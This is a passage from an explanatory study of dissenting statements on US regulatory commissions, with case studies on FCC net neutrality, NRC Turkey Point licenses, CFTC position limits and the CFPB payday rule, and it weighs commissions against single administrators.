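Members of Congress, the White House and later commissioners can use a dissent at any time, while judges consider one only when somebody sues over the rule. Some lawmakers and officials have based a bill or a repeal on a dissent's arguments, but as with judges, they may have wanted to act anyway.

### Dissents as fire alarms

Congress gives commissions broad powers and then struggles to see how they use them. In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for legislators to monitor agencies. In "police patrols", legislators regularly sample an agency's work to look for violations. With "fire alarms", they wait for citizens or interest groups to complain, which takes far less of their time. Jacobs extends the fire alarm idea to dissenting commissioners, who see the agency from the inside and complain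 in public.

A majority's decision is unsigned, so legislators learn little from it about any one commissioner. Dissenters sign their statements and often write more bluntly. In 1976, Glen Robinson compared the FCC's method of choosing between rival applicants for a broadcast license to a medieval trial by ordeal. Dissenters also accuse colleagues of straying from the law, as Suedeen Kelly did when she called a FERC proposal on contract changes an abdication of the agency's duties. Others object to poor procedure. Philip Moeller complained in 2009 that FERC had updated its charges for hydroelectric projects on government land without asking for public comment. Congressional staff can learn of these complaints without reading the Federal Register, because they follow the trade press, which covers dissents.

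Jacobs thinks dissents work best as alarms when they are rare, because legislators stop paying attention to frequent ones. If she is right, each of the FTC's many recent dissents probably carried less weight than one from the years when its commissioners seldom dissented. But a survey of congressional staff by Joel Aberbach, which she cites, found that they also did a good deal of routine monitoring of agencies. Frequent dissents are useful for that, since each one adds to the record of what a commissioner thinks.

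She calls this help to Congress a matter of luck because the statutes creating agencies do not mention separate statements. That is too sweeping, since Congress has deliberately protected dissents at least once, in the 1992 statute that requires the CFTC to publish them in full.

Presidents can also learn from dissents. Jacobs suggests that a president who finds a commissioner opposed to a policy can choose the next nominee with that policy in mind, adjust the agency's budget, or work out whom to lobby. This applies mostly to commissioners from the president's own party. A president who chose the chair learns little when a minority commissioner objects to the chair's rule, but more when one of his own appointees does, as Cheryl LaFleur did at FERC in 2012.

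### A dissent that led to a bill

In September 2008, after a summer of record oil prices, the CFTC's staff recommended new steps on swap dealers, which sell private contracts that track commodity prices and are traded outside the regulated exchanges. Commissioner Bart Chilton dissented from the report because he thought the recommendations were too weak, and he urged the commission to ask Congress for specific new powers. Later that month, Senator Carl Levin introduced a bill to grant them, telling the Senate it was "consistent with CFTC Commissioner Chilton's dissenting views". The bill died in committee, but in 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act gave the CFTC and the SEC authority over swaps.

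Chilton may have influenced what Levin put in the bill, but Levin was already interested in the subject and had been investigating speculation in energy markets since at least 2006. Dodd-Frank was a response to the financial crisis, in which swaps had nearly destroyed the insurer AIG. Jacobs's other examples are similar. Senator Kelly Ayotte, a Republican, cited Commissioner Robert McDowell's dissent when she argued against FCC rules on internet providers in 2011. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, cited CFTC Commissioner Sharon Bowen's dissent in 2016 to attack a rule on bank collateral. All three senators used a dissent by a member of their own party to support a position that fitted the party's.

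It is just as hard to show that a dissent led to a hearing. In March 2015, a House subcommittee held an oversight hearing on the FCC a week after the agency published Ajit Pai's dissent from its net neutrality order. Pai had written that the FCC was changing course only because President Obama had told it to. At the hearing, a member made much the same complaint about White House influence, but credited news reports, including the Wall Street Journal's (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2015). Reporters seem to have raised this concern before Pai did.

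### Net neutrality

Net neutrality rules bar internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic and from charging websites for faster delivery. The FCC's power to issue them depends on a distinction in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. A "telecommunications service" carries a customer's information unchanged, and the FCC can regulate its provider much like a telephone company under Title II of the Communications Act. An "information service" also lets customers store, process or retrieve information, and the FCC regulates it lightly.

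The FCC put cable broadband in the second category in 2002, and the Supreme Court upheld that choice in 2005. In 2014, the D.C. Circuit struck down most of the FCC's earlier net neutrality rules because the FCC was treating providers like telephone companies without classifying them that way. The FCC's Democratic majority responded in February 2015 by moving broadband into the first category in a 3–2 vote. Pai and Michael O'Rielly, the two Republicans, dissented.

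Pai's dissent, in the FCC's *Protecting and Promoting the Open Internet* (2015), starts from the claim that the internet was not broken. He argued that the FCC lacked the authority to reclassify broadband and that the new rules would discourage investment. He noted that American providers invested $562 per household in wired networks, compared with $244 in Europe, where governments generally regulate broadband as a utility. In a one-page legal summary that the FCC (2015) released, he added that the agency had never proposed the rules it adopted, because its 2014 notice had avoided Title II.

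The providers sued, and in June 2016 the D.C. Circuit upheld the order 2–1. It deferred to the FCC's reading of the statute under *Chevron* and rejected the argument about notice. Pai praised the dissenting judge and urged the challengers to continue their challenge (*Statement of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai*, 2016).

They didn't need to win, because President Trump made Pai chair in January 2017. The commission proposed repealing the rules in May and voted 3–2 to repeal them in December. According to Steptoe's *Restoring Internet Freedom Declaratory Ruling, Report and Order, and Order*, the majority removed the bans on blocking, slowing and paid priority and relied instead on requiring providers to disclose their practices. The table compares Pai's dissent with the proposal (FCC, *Restoring Internet Freedom*, 2017) and the final repeal (FCC, *Restoring Internet Freedom*, 2018).

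| Subject | Pai's dissent in 2015 | The FCC under Pai |
|---|---|---|
| History | Twenty years of bipartisan support for an unregulated internet | Almost twenty years of growth under a bipartisan, light-touch approach |
| The 2015 decision | "a monumental shift toward government control of the Internet" | "a massive and unprecedented shift in favor of government control of the Internet" |
| Legal category | Internet access always involves more than transmission | Providers inextricably combine transmission with information processing |
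| Mobile broadband | A separate section of the law forbids regulating it under Title II | Reclassified as a private mobile service |
| General standard for providers' conduct | Gives the FCC almost unlimited discretion | Abolished |
| Investment | The rules will reduce it | The rules have reduced it |

The repeal matches the dissent in structure and sometimes almost in wording. Reused arguments are weak evidence of influence, though, when members of a party have long shared them. Both texts quote the 1996 act's phrase about an internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", and the FCC had concluded in a 1998 report to Congress that internet access was an information service. Pai also wrote the dissent and ran the agency that drafted the repeal, so the similarity may show only that he had not changed his mind. His fellow dissenter, O'Rielly, had not changed his mind either. In *Statement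 of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*, he recalled in 2017 that he had opposed the rules for lack of evidence of harm, and he voted to begin the repeal.

Any Republican majority would probably have repealed the rules, since Republican commissioners had also opposed the FCC's earlier set in 2010. Pai proposed the repeal less than four months after he became chair, and his dissent may have made it faster because much of the case was already written. But the 2015 dissent had only predicted that investment would fall. By 2017 the majority needed evidence that it had fallen, and economists disputed whether it had. Pai had also warned that new broadband fees might be only months away, but the FCC had not imposed them by the time it repealed the rules.

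The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the repeal in 2019, three years after it had upheld the opposite classification. Under *Chevron* the court could accept both readings as reasonable, which left the choice to whichever party held the commission's majority.

Jessica Rosenworcel, a Democrat, had voted for the 2015 net neutrality rules and dissented from their repeal. She wrote that the repeal deserved to be "revisited, reexamined, and ultimately reversed", according to Gizmodo's *FCC Releases Final Text of Order Killing Net Neutrality*. She became chair in 2021 but lacked a third Democratic vote until Anna Gomez joined in September 2023. The next month the commission proposed restoring the rules, and it adopted them 3–2 in April 2024. Rosenworcel already had her arguments, so the third vote explains the timing.

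Pai's dissent is easier to trace in the next round of dissents. Brendan Carr cited it by name in the statement the FCC published with his vote against the 2024 order. Pai had called the 2015 rules a plan that "won't work to solve a problem that doesn't exist". A 2023 statement against the proposal, also published by the FCC, uses nearly the same words about Title II.

The Sixth Circuit suspended the FCC's restored net neutrality rules in August 2024 and vacated them on January 2, 2025. Because *Loper Bright* had overruled *Chevron*, the judges chose the better reading of the statute themselves and held that broadband is an information service (Congressional Research Service, *No More Deference*, 2025). They wrote, "Applying Loper Bright means we can end the FCC's vacillations" (quoted in Mondaq, *Sixth Circuit Blocks Net Neutrality*, 2025).

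Pai's reading of the statute won after ten years, but that doesn't show his dissent persuaded the judges, since internet providers had argued for the same reading all along. A later Democratic majority would need a new statute or a more favorable court. State net neutrality laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*.

### Turkey Point

The NRC's reversal on reactor licenses is better evidence of a dissent's influence, because the later majority cited the dissent as its reason. The NRC first licenses reactors for up to 40 years and can renew a license for 20 years at a time. Florida Power & Light applied for a second renewal at Turkey Point, near Miami, which would let two reactors run for 80 years. The National Environmental Policy Act requires the NRC to study the environmental effects before it renews a license.

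To avoid studying the same effects at every plant, the NRC wrote a generic study in 1996 and revised it in 2013. The study settled some issues, known as Category 1, for all plants. The NRC's regulations let "those applicants seeking an initial renewed license" rely on the study for those issues. In 2019, a licensing board decided that applicants for a second renewal could rely on it too. Abreu (2019), in *Judge Abreu, Concurring in Part, and Dissenting in Part*, disagreed because the regulation plainly covers only an "initial" renewal.

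In April 2020, the NRC upheld the board 3–1, with Commissioner Jeff Baran dissenting. The majority reasoned that the regulation did not forbid second-time applicants from using the generic study, and that the study's glossary defined the renewal term broadly enough to include them. Baran replied that a rule naming first-time applicants leaves out the others. He cited an appendix where the staff had written that the 2013 revision covered only one initial renewal period. He added that the majority's logic would let the NRC use the study for a renewal from year 200 to year 220. In a separate part of its opinion, the majority accused him of inserting the word "only" into the regulation.

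Two members of that majority had left by February 2022. Christopher Hanson, who had joined the commission after the Turkey Point vote, was now chair, and he and Baran outvoted David Wright 2–1 to reverse the decision. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2022) bases the reversal on "the legal analysis described in these dissents", meaning Baran's dissent and a partial dissent he and Hanson had issued in a similar case about the Peach Bottom plant.

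The later majority adopted Baran's conclusion and repeated whole sentences of his dissent almost word for word, along with his count of 33 sites that had applied for a first renewal in 2006 or later. He had used that count to explain why the NRC would update the study every ten years even if it covered only first renewals. The later majority dropped the 200-year example. It also strengthened his answer to one of the 2020 majority's main objections, that other sections of the regulations told the staff to rely on the generic study in every renewal. It wrote that those sections dated from 1996, when the study covered only first renewals, which filled a gap that the 2020 majority's reply to the dissent had exposed.

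Wright objected that his colleagues were relying on "nothing other than the information and arguments previously considered and rejected". If he was right, the result changed because the commissioners had changed. They also split along party lines both times. Baran's dissent certainly influenced the text of the reversal, but its influence on the vote is uncertain. Hanson could read the dissent when he arrived, and it may have persuaded him, or he may have reached the same view from Judge Abreu's opinion and the briefs of the environmental groups challenging the licenses. Those groups' appeal also gave the new majority an open case in which to act.

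The NRC left the licenses it had already issued in place, but shortened them to end in 2032 and 2033, when the first renewals were due to expire, until the staff completed a proper review. It also stopped issuing other second renewals, creating new hurdles and delays for at least 20 reactors, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Dramatically Reconsiders SLR Approvals, Sets New Conditions for Nuclear Life Extensions*. Wright, who opposed the reversal, agreed that the licenses should stay in place because companies had understandably relied on the 2020 decision. Opponents of the licenses argued that Baran's dissent had given the companies enough warning.

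In September 2024, after a 240-page supplemental review, the NRC restored the Turkey Point licenses' expiration dates of 2052 and 2053, as Nuclear News' *NRC restores expiration dates for renewed Turkey Point licenses* (2024) reports. That year it also issued a rule, after public comment, that extended the generic study to second renewals, so commissioners no longer have to debate the meaning of "initial".

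### Position limits at the CFTC

A position limit caps how many contracts one trader may hold in a commodity such as wheat or oil, so that speculators cannot distort its price. In Dodd-Frank, Congress told the CFTC to set such limits "as appropriate". In October 2011, the commission voted 3–2 to limit positions in 28 commodity futures contracts and the swaps linked to them. Scott O'Malia and Jill Sommers, the two Republicans, dissented. O'Malia's main objection was that the law required the CFTC to first find that the limits were necessary to curb harmful speculation, while the majority believed that Congress had ordered them outright. Michael Dunn, a Democrat who voted for the rule, had said earlier that year that the staff could find no reliable economic analysis showing that excessive speculation was affecting the markets.

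In September 2012, two weeks before the limits were due to take effect, Judge Robert Wilkins of the federal district court in Washington vacated the rule. He held that the statute was ambiguous and that the majority had been wrong to treat it as clear. He did not adopt O'Malia's reading, and sent the question back to the commission to decide using its own expertise. The CFTC proposed new limits in 2013 and 2016 but did not finalize either one.

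In October 2020, a Republican majority adopted limits on 25 contracts, again by 3–2. It concluded that the law requires a finding of necessity, as O'Malia had argued, and made that finding for all 25 contracts. The two Democrats dissented.

Neither O'Malia nor Sommers was still a commissioner, so the new majority was not repeating its members' old opinions. But it had other reasons to take up O'Malia's argument, because the judge had told the CFTC to settle the question and the trade associations that won the case had pressed the same reading. A citation of O'Malia in the 2020 rule would show that the majority had read him, but not that he changed its decision. The change of party did not lead to repeal here either. Republicans adopted limits, on a theory that gave the CFTC more freedom to choose which commodities to cover.

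### Do minority votes predict policy?

Central banks offer a cleaner test, because a committee votes on the same question many times a year and each member votes for a specific number. The Bank of England publishes how each of the nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee votes on interest rates. In 2004, the economist Petra Gerlach-Kristen measured disagreement as the average rate that members voted for minus the rate the committee set. If six members vote to keep the rate at 5 percent and three vote for 5.25 percent, the average vote is 5.083 percent and the difference is 0.083 percentage points. A positive difference means that the minority wants higher rates.

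She found that the gap helped predict the committee's next rate changes, even after she accounted for what financial markets expected. Roman Horváth and two colleagues later found that votes were also informative in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Sweden. In their model, votes are informative only if members receive imperfect information about the right rate and vote independently enough for their differences to show, rather than all following the chair.

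These results are about prediction, and the dissenters may not have changed anyone's mind. They may have noticed inflation a month before their colleagues, in which case a dissent is still useful to outsiders.

At the Bank of England, members who outvoted a colleague one month could agree with that colleague the next. On the regulatory commissions, by contrast, no commissioner who had supported the original decision on net neutrality, Turkey Point or position limits later voted to reverse it. Each reversal came only after new members had joined. The commission dissents therefore predicted what the dissenters' party would do with a majority, which observers could mostly have guessed from the commissioners' parties.

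Public Knowledge argues that a dissent gives opponents a roadmap for when control changes, and that bipartisan decisions are harder to reverse. To test whether dissents make reversal more likely, researchers could compare how often a new majority reversed split-vote and unanimous rules of similar importance. But a dissent might only mark the rules that the other party already disliked.

Comparing how the new majority treated different parts of a single rule would help more. If it repealed the parts the dissenters had attacked and kept equally controversial ones they had overlooked, the dissent probably shaped the reversal. Repeating the dissent's mistakes would be good evidence too, since two people can reach the same sound argument independently but seldom make the same odd error.

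### The cost of swinging rules

Suppose companies must spend $12 million to prepare for a rule that then prevents $4 million of harm each year. The rule breaks even after three years and yields a net gain of $28 million after ten. Now suppose that a majority takes two years to write the rule, loses control after four, and sees its successors repeal the rule a year later. The rule has been in force for three years, so it has only broken even. A weaker rule that costs $8 million, prevents $2.5 million of harm a year and has both parties' support would yield a net gain of $17 million if it lasted ten years. The chair may therefore do better to accept a compromise she thinks is too weak, even if she has the votes for a stronger rule.

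The same figures can support a quick reversal. If the rule prevents no harm and costs companies $4 million a year to follow, they save that amount for each year sooner that a dissent helps end it. Policy swings are most wasteful when a rule requires large upfront spending, and a reversal does the least damage when the agency protects people who relied on the old policy. At Turkey Point, the NRC protected the company by leaving its licenses in place, so the reactors could keep running while the staff did the missing work. The company still spent two and a half years uncertain about the licenses' later expiration dates.

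Internet providers had less certainty. The 2015 rules were in force for about three years, and the 2024 rules never took effect. In his dissent from the 2015 order, Pai had warned that vague rules would make businesses hold back investment, and that nobody could trust the agency's promise not to regulate prices because a later commission could abandon it. A later commission could also undo his own repeal, and the next Democratic majority reversed it.

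Agencies may lawfully change their policies if they explain why, so better reasoning alone will not stop policy swings. *Loper Bright* limits one kind of swing, in which each majority adopts a new reading of the same statute, by leaving the interpretation to judges. A commission can still reverse itself where Congress has given it discretion, and in individual cases, as the FTC did when it set aside its order against the AI writing tool Rytr. Policy has also swung with elections at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which has a single director rather than a commission.

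## The case for a single administrator

When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010, it gave one director the powers that a commission usually shares. Sitaraman and Dobkin (2019), in *The Choice Between Single Director Agencies and Multimember Commissions*, argue that Congress should choose a single director by default, and some AI bills introduced in 2026 would give one director such powers. Sitaraman and Dobkin distinguish how many people lead an agency from whether the president can fire them, two questions that people often confuse. Datla and Revesz make the same distinction in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*. They surveyed agencies for removal protection, multimember structure, partisan balance and other marks of independence, and found that no single feature defines an independent agency.

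The best-known argument against a single administrator came from Brett Kavanaugh, then a D.C. Circuit judge, in a case about the mortgage lender PHH. The CFPB had accused PHH of taking kickbacks from mortgage insurers. An administrative law judge ordered it to pay $6.4 million, and in 2015 the director, Richard Cordray, raised that to $109 million. In a 2016 opinion and a 2018 dissent, Kavanaugh objected that one official held enormous power alone. On a commission, he argued, nobody can act against a company without persuading a majority, an interest group has more people to win over, and a dissent warns Congress and the public when the majority goes too far.

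The blog post *What Would a CFPB Commission Have Done Differently?* (Credit Slips, 2017) challenged supporters of a commission to name the overreach it would have prevented. The PHH penalty is a fair answer, but Cordray's party would probably have held three of the five seats, so a commission would most likely have imposed the same penalty, with a dissent. A dissenter could have argued that Cordray was abandoning a reading of the kickback law that lenders had relied on, but PHH's lawyers made that argument themselves, and the D.C. Circuit accepted it.

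Kavanaugh would have kept the single director and let the president fire him at will, rather than replace him with a commission. The Supreme Court adopted the same remedy in 2020. Kavanaugh objected mainly to a single director whom the president could not fire at will.

### Speed, blame and capture

Sitaraman and Dobkin say a single head carries out an agency's mission more effectively. They reject what they call the "safeguards of liberty fallacy", the belief that a slow agency protects people from government. Delay also harms people, such as borrowers whom a lender is cheating. A commission that is slow to adopt a bad rule may also be just as slow to repeal it.

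Consumer groups made the same case for the CFPB. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Single director not commission should head consumer financial agency* (2010) warned that a commission would bring industry influence and costly delays. A letter published as the Constitutional Accountability Center's *CFPB* credits the single director with quick action and cites the agency's settlement with Wells Fargo, whose employees had opened accounts without customers' permission. The settlement is weak evidence of speed, because it came in 2016, three years after the Los Angeles Times exposed the bank's sales practices.

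*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, models the trade-off between accepting bad projects and rejecting good ones. As an invented example, suppose an agency considers 100 useful rules and 100 harmful ones, and any one official would approve 80 of the useful rules and 30 of the harmful ones.

| Who decides | Useful rules approved | Harmful rules approved |
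|---|---|---|
| One administrator | 80 | 30 |
| Five members judging separately, three votes needed | 94 | 16 |
| Five members judging separately, four votes needed | 74 | 3 |
| Five members, three of whom always vote together | 80 | 30 |

If members judge separately, a majority vote does better than one administrator on both kinds of rule, so Kavanaugh's check need not mean fewer useful rules. Requiring four votes does mean fewer. Sitaraman and Dobkin say that defenders of commissions ignore polarization. This matters because when three members vote as a bloc, as in the last row, the commission decides exactly as one person would but takes longer.

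Supporters of a single administrator also argue that it makes it clearer whom to blame. Responsibility is less clear on a commission whose chair controls the staff and agenda, because the other members share the blame for choices they barely influenced. But Croston (2014) argues in *The Chairman or the Board?*, a history of who appoints agency staff, that commissions are more accountable to Congress. Several Senate-confirmed members may leak politically important information to legislators and compete for their favor, while an administrator who depends on the president has less reason to do so.

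Sitaraman and Dobkin, contrary to Kavanaugh, suspect that commissions are more prone to capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it regulates. *Collegiality and efficiency in bureaucracy* (Bergman and Fredén, 2022) gives some support to their view. It concludes that a single decision-maker outperforms a group when the regulated firms' interests are aligned, and tentatively suggests that a lower risk of capture is the reason. Interests were not aligned in the dispute over pipeline fuel, where gas utilities and pipelines wanted opposite things from FERC and each side had a reason to expose the other's influence.

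It is less clear which design has the advantage in expertise. The Constitutional Accountability Center, which defended the CFPB's single director, elsewhere praises commissions for combining the knowledge of several experts. An administrator can hire the same economists and engineers, though they would be subordinates. Feinstein and Zaring found that ordinary commissioners now leave sooner, so they have less time to become experts in office.

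Sitaraman and Dobkin accept that deliberation and dissent have some value but think supporters greatly exaggerate it. The senators' use of commissioners' dissents supports this view, because they mostly cited the dissents to back positions they already held. The pipeline case is evidence against it, because the court sent FERC's decision back for failing to answer Commissioner Wellinghoff's objections.

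### Ash and Kemeny

Presidents have wanted agencies to have single heads for longer than scholars have argued about the idea. Until the 1880s, nearly every federal agency had one, according to Croston. After the Supreme Court ruled in 1935 that Franklin Roosevelt could not fire a Republican FTC commissioner, he set up the Brownlow Committee, which said commissions had failed as managers. When Harry Truman began moving administrative powers to the commissions' chairs, Senator Edwin Johnson, a fellow Democrat, complained that Truman wanted "one-man agencies".

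The broadest proposal came in January 1971 from the Ash Council, a panel under the industrialist Roy Ash that advised President Nixon on organizing the government. It wanted single administrators, answerable to the president, to take over most of the work of the commissions that regulated transport, power, securities and consumer protection. The council thought group leadership diffused responsibility and kept regulators from coordinating with the rest of the government. It would have kept the FCC as a smaller commission because of broadcasting's influence on public opinion. Congress did not adopt the plan, but the council's recommendation the year before had led to the creation of the EPA.

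The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania revived the idea of a single administrator. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was badly damaged, though little radiation escaped. President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), a panel of 12 led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The panel recommended replacing the five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission with a single administrator.

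The Kemeny panel found that the commissioners were unclear about their role and had isolated themselves from both licensing and management. They decided only about a quarter of licensing cases, leaving the rest to an appeal board, and had adopted strict rules against talking to key staff about pending cases. During the accident, the commissioners, the staff in the suburbs and the people at the plant communicated badly with one another. The panel doubted that five commissioners with equal authority could manage an emergency or even run the agency.

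Many of the NRC's other failings had little to do with having five commissioners. The agency concentrated on equipment and neglected operator training, and a single administrator could have done the same. The panel's better argument was that only an outsider with the power to reorganize and bring in new people would change the staff's attitudes.

The findings of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island include an episode that supports both a commission and a single administrator. In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio interrupted emergency cooling, much as those at Three Mile Island later did. An NRC inspector raised the problem in 1978 and made no progress for about five months. He then went to two NRC commissioners, who thought it worth pursuing. Having several commissioners gave him more people to approach, but he reached them only a week before the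 accident.

The panel wanted the administrator to have critics. It proposed that the president be able to fire the administrator at will, and that an outside committee of up to 15 people report on the agency's performance at least once a year. It also wanted to strengthen the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of part-time experts. In 1976, the advisory committee had recommended further study of possible accidents before the damaged reactor began commercial operation. The NRC's staff had classified this as a "generic" issue affecting many plants, and the agency had licensed the reactor without resolving it. Under the proposal, the advisory committee could raise any safety issue in a licensing case and require the agency to respond formally. The D.C. Circuit later imposed a similar duty to respond on majorities whose colleagues dissent.

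### What Carter did instead

In December 1979, Carter said he agreed with the intent of the panel's recommendations, but he chose to keep the commission and strengthen its chair instead of replacing it with a single administrator (Carter 1979, *Remarks Announcing Actions in Response to the Commission's Report*). The new chair would come from outside the NRC, run it from day to day and take charge in emergencies. Carter also promised an independent advisory committee to monitor progress. In a message to Congress the following May, he wrote that he wanted better management "while preserving the advantages of the Commission form" (Carter 1980).

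The arguments for keeping several members were more about policy than management. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, judged the NRC complacent in its first five years. According to a summary of GAO's *Reorganization Plan No 1 of 1980*, the agency still thought a commission was better for deciding nuclear policy and a stronger chair was better for daily operations.

The commissioners opposed Carter's plan. In testimony recorded in the *Statement of John F. Ahearne*, they said it combined the worst features of a single administrator and a commission. A chair who controlled the staff could shape policy papers before the other commissioners saw them and decide what information those commissioners received. The White House could then secretly influence the agency through the chair, without the open responsibility that a single administrator would bear. Ahearne, the interim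 chair, disagreed with his colleagues and had preferred a single head.

The final *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* met some of these objections. It left policy, rules and licensing decisions with the full commission, and when it was unclear whether a matter was the commission's to decide, a majority of commissioners settled the question. The chair had to keep the others "fully and currently informed". In an emergency at a particular plant, the chair could act alone but had to report to the others afterwards. The plan allowed any employee to go straight to any commissioner about a critical safety problem that nobody was properly addressing, as the inspector had done in 1979.

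Thirty years later, a dispute over Yucca Mountain showed that the commissioners' fear about information was reasonable. In June 2011, the NRC's inspector general reported that Chairman Gregory Jaczko had given his colleagues uneven information about his plan to end the agency's review of the waste site, although he had stayed within his budget powers. That October, the other four commissioners, two from each party, complained to the White House about his conduct. Jaczko announced his resignation the next May. A single administrator would have had no fellow commissioners to complain, and could have ended the review without having to tell anyone in advance.

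### When a commission ties

Opponents of commissions often cite the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign-finance law. Four of its six members must agree before it can investigate a complaint. According to a count that Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, published as she left in 2017, members tied on 2.9 percent of the substantive votes in enforcement cases closed in 2006 and on 30 percent in 2016. Ravel wanted stricter enforcement, and including routine votes would lower the percentages, but the increase is too large to be explained by her counting method alone.

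A tie doesn't formally end a case, because the FEC dismisses a matter only when a majority votes to do so (Moore, 2025). From 2021, Democratic commissioners got around the Republicans, who were blocking investigations, by refusing to close some tied cases. The FEC also needs four votes to defend itself in court, so some complainants won their lawsuits against it by default and could then sue the accused directly.

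Congress gave the FEC six seats so that neither party could use it against the other, but an even number of seats allows tie votes. A five-member commission avoids most ties, and the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Senator Warren's Proposed Anticorruption Agency Should Be Headed By a Multi-Member Commission* (2018) recommends an odd number of seats for this reason. But vacancies can still produce ties or leave a commission without a quorum. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026) reports that a growing number of commissions have lost their quorums, and with them the legal power to act, often because the president removed members. An agency with a single administrator can usually continue under an acting one.

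The effect of a tie depends on what happens if the commission doesn't act. A tie usually blocks a request at the NRC and an investigation at the FEC. At FERC, a tie can give a company what it asked for, because a utility's new rates take effect after 60 days unless the commission stops them. In 2014, FERC's four members split 2–2 over the results of an auction that set about $3 billion in payments to New England power plants, and the payments went ahead. The advocacy group Public Citizen sued, but the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2016 that it had nothing to review because FERC had issued no order.

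Congress changed this in 2018. If a FERC tie now lets a rate take effect, the law treats the result as an order that people can challenge in court, and every commissioner must write a statement explaining their position. In the autumn of 2021, with a seat vacant, FERC tied twice in about two weeks. The two Democrats favored a new pricing rule for PJM, the grid operator that serves much of the mid-Atlantic, and the two Republicans opposed it. The Republicans favored a new electricity-trading market in the Southeast, and the Democrats opposed it. Both proposals took effect.

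Power companies challenged the PJM rule, and the Third Circuit upheld it in 2023. There was no majority opinion, so the court relied on the commissioners' individual statements for the agency's reasons. The D.C. Circuit does something similar with the FEC, reviewing the reasons of the members who voted against investigating. This approach lets courts review a deadlock but doesn't break it, whereas a single administrator would have had to choose.

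### Who objects when one person decides

An administrator has no colleagues who can dissent, but other people can object. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews drafts of major rules and can send them back. In 2011, Lisa Jackson, the EPA administrator, wanted to tighten the limit on ozone, the main ingredient of smog, from 75 to 70 parts per billion. President Obama asked her to withdraw the rule, and the office's head, Cass Sunstein, returned it with a public letter giving reasons. The EPA adopted 70 parts per billion four years later. Unlike a dissent, the letter stopped the rule. But the office works for the president, so it can't be expected to object when the president presses the agency to do something unwise.

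Outside scientists are freer to do that. The Clean Air Act gives the EPA a committee of seven scientific advisers and requires the agency to explain any important departure from their recommendations. In 2006, the committee advised lowering the annual limit on fine soot from 15 micrograms per cubic meter to 13 or 14. The administrator, Stephen Johnson, kept it at 15, and the committee wrote to him that this left too little margin of safety. States and health groups sued. In 2009, the D.C. Circuit held that Johnson had not adequately explained why 15 was enough and told the EPA to reconsider. The EPA lowered the limit to 12 in 2012.

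The committee's objection did much of what a good dissent does. It stated a specific disagreement before the decision, the law required an answer, and judges found the answer inadequate. It also concerned a question that scientists were better placed to answer than commissioners. The committee's weakness is that the administrator appoints its members. A new administrator dismissed the whole committee in 2021, and another did so in 2025.

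An inspector general, who audits and investigates an agency from within, has legal access to internal records and so can find out things that a minority commissioner can't. In February 2005, the EPA's inspector general reported that senior managers had told staff to work toward a preset limit on mercury from power plants. The EPA issued a mercury rule the next month anyway, and in 2008 the D.C. Circuit vacated it for a different reason. Inspectors general usually examine how officials made a decision rather than whether it was right. A president can also remove them easily, as President Trump did when he fired about 17 in one night in January 2025.

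At an agency with a single head, the closest equivalent to a dissent may be a formal appeal by the agency's own scientists. In 2016, the Food and Drug Administration, which has one commissioner, was considering eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease in boys. The main study had only 12 patients, and outside advisers voted 7–6 that the evidence did not support accelerated approval. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug center, decided to approve it. Ellis Unger, a senior official under her, appealed through the agency's procedure for scientific disputes because he thought the boys had made too little of the missing muscle protein to benefit. Commissioner Robert Califf deferred to Woodcock, and the agency approved the drug that September.

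The agency published the internal memos with the approval, so doctors and insurers could read Unger's reasons. He was harder to dismiss as partisan than a minority commissioner would have been, because no party had chosen him. But he could appeal only to the officials above him, and he had no vote to trade for changes to the decision. Internal dissent procedures also suit disputes over evidence better than disputes over whether an agency should regulate at all, which is what commissioners argue about most.

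### Payday loans at the CFPB

A single head might reverse policy faster than a commission, since only one person has to change. Public Citizen's *What is the optimal structure for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau?* quotes the law professor Jolina Cuaresma, who argues that the CFPB's design politicized it and that policy became less certain after its first director, Richard Cordray, left. She recommends restructuring the agency. The CFPB's rule on payday loans, small loans that borrowers usually repay from their next paycheck, only partly supports her argument.

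Cordray issued the rule in October 2017 and resigned the next month. It required lenders to check that borrowers could afford to repay, and limited repeated attempts to withdraw money from their bank accounts. In January 2018, less than two months after taking over as acting director, Mick Mulvaney announced that the agency would reconsider the rule. He also dropped a lawsuit against four online lenders. In July 2020, the next director, Kathy Kraninger, repealed the repayment check before it had applied to any loan, but kept the limits on withdrawals.

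The FCC took 11 months to repeal its net neutrality rules after Pai became chair. The CFPB took more than two and a half years to repeal a rule after Cordray left, because a single director has to go through the same public comments and prepare for the same lawsuits as a commission. The single director was faster at decisions that need no rulemaking, such as dropping a lawsuit.

Control of the CFPB also changed faster. Kraninger resigned at President Biden's request on the day of his inauguration in January 2021, while the FCC's Democrats did not get a third vote until September 2023. Yet the FCC's Democrats restored net neutrality and Rohit Chopra, Biden's CFPB director, never restored the repayment check, so the commission reversed itself more often on these two rules. The limits on withdrawals survived a lawsuit that reached the Supreme Court and stayed on the books. But when they were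 due to apply in March 2025, the CFPB said it would not prioritize enforcing them.

Two contentious rules are too few to show which design is steadier. The vacancy at the FCC delayed one reversal by accident, and Chopra had other priorities. But the payday case shows what happened to internal objections. Jonathan Lanning, an economist who had worked on the repeal, wrote a memo accusing political appointees of pressing staff to distort the research behind it. The public learned of the memo from The New York Times in April 2020, and three months later the agency published the repeal without a dissent.

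## Minority seats when the president can fire commissioners

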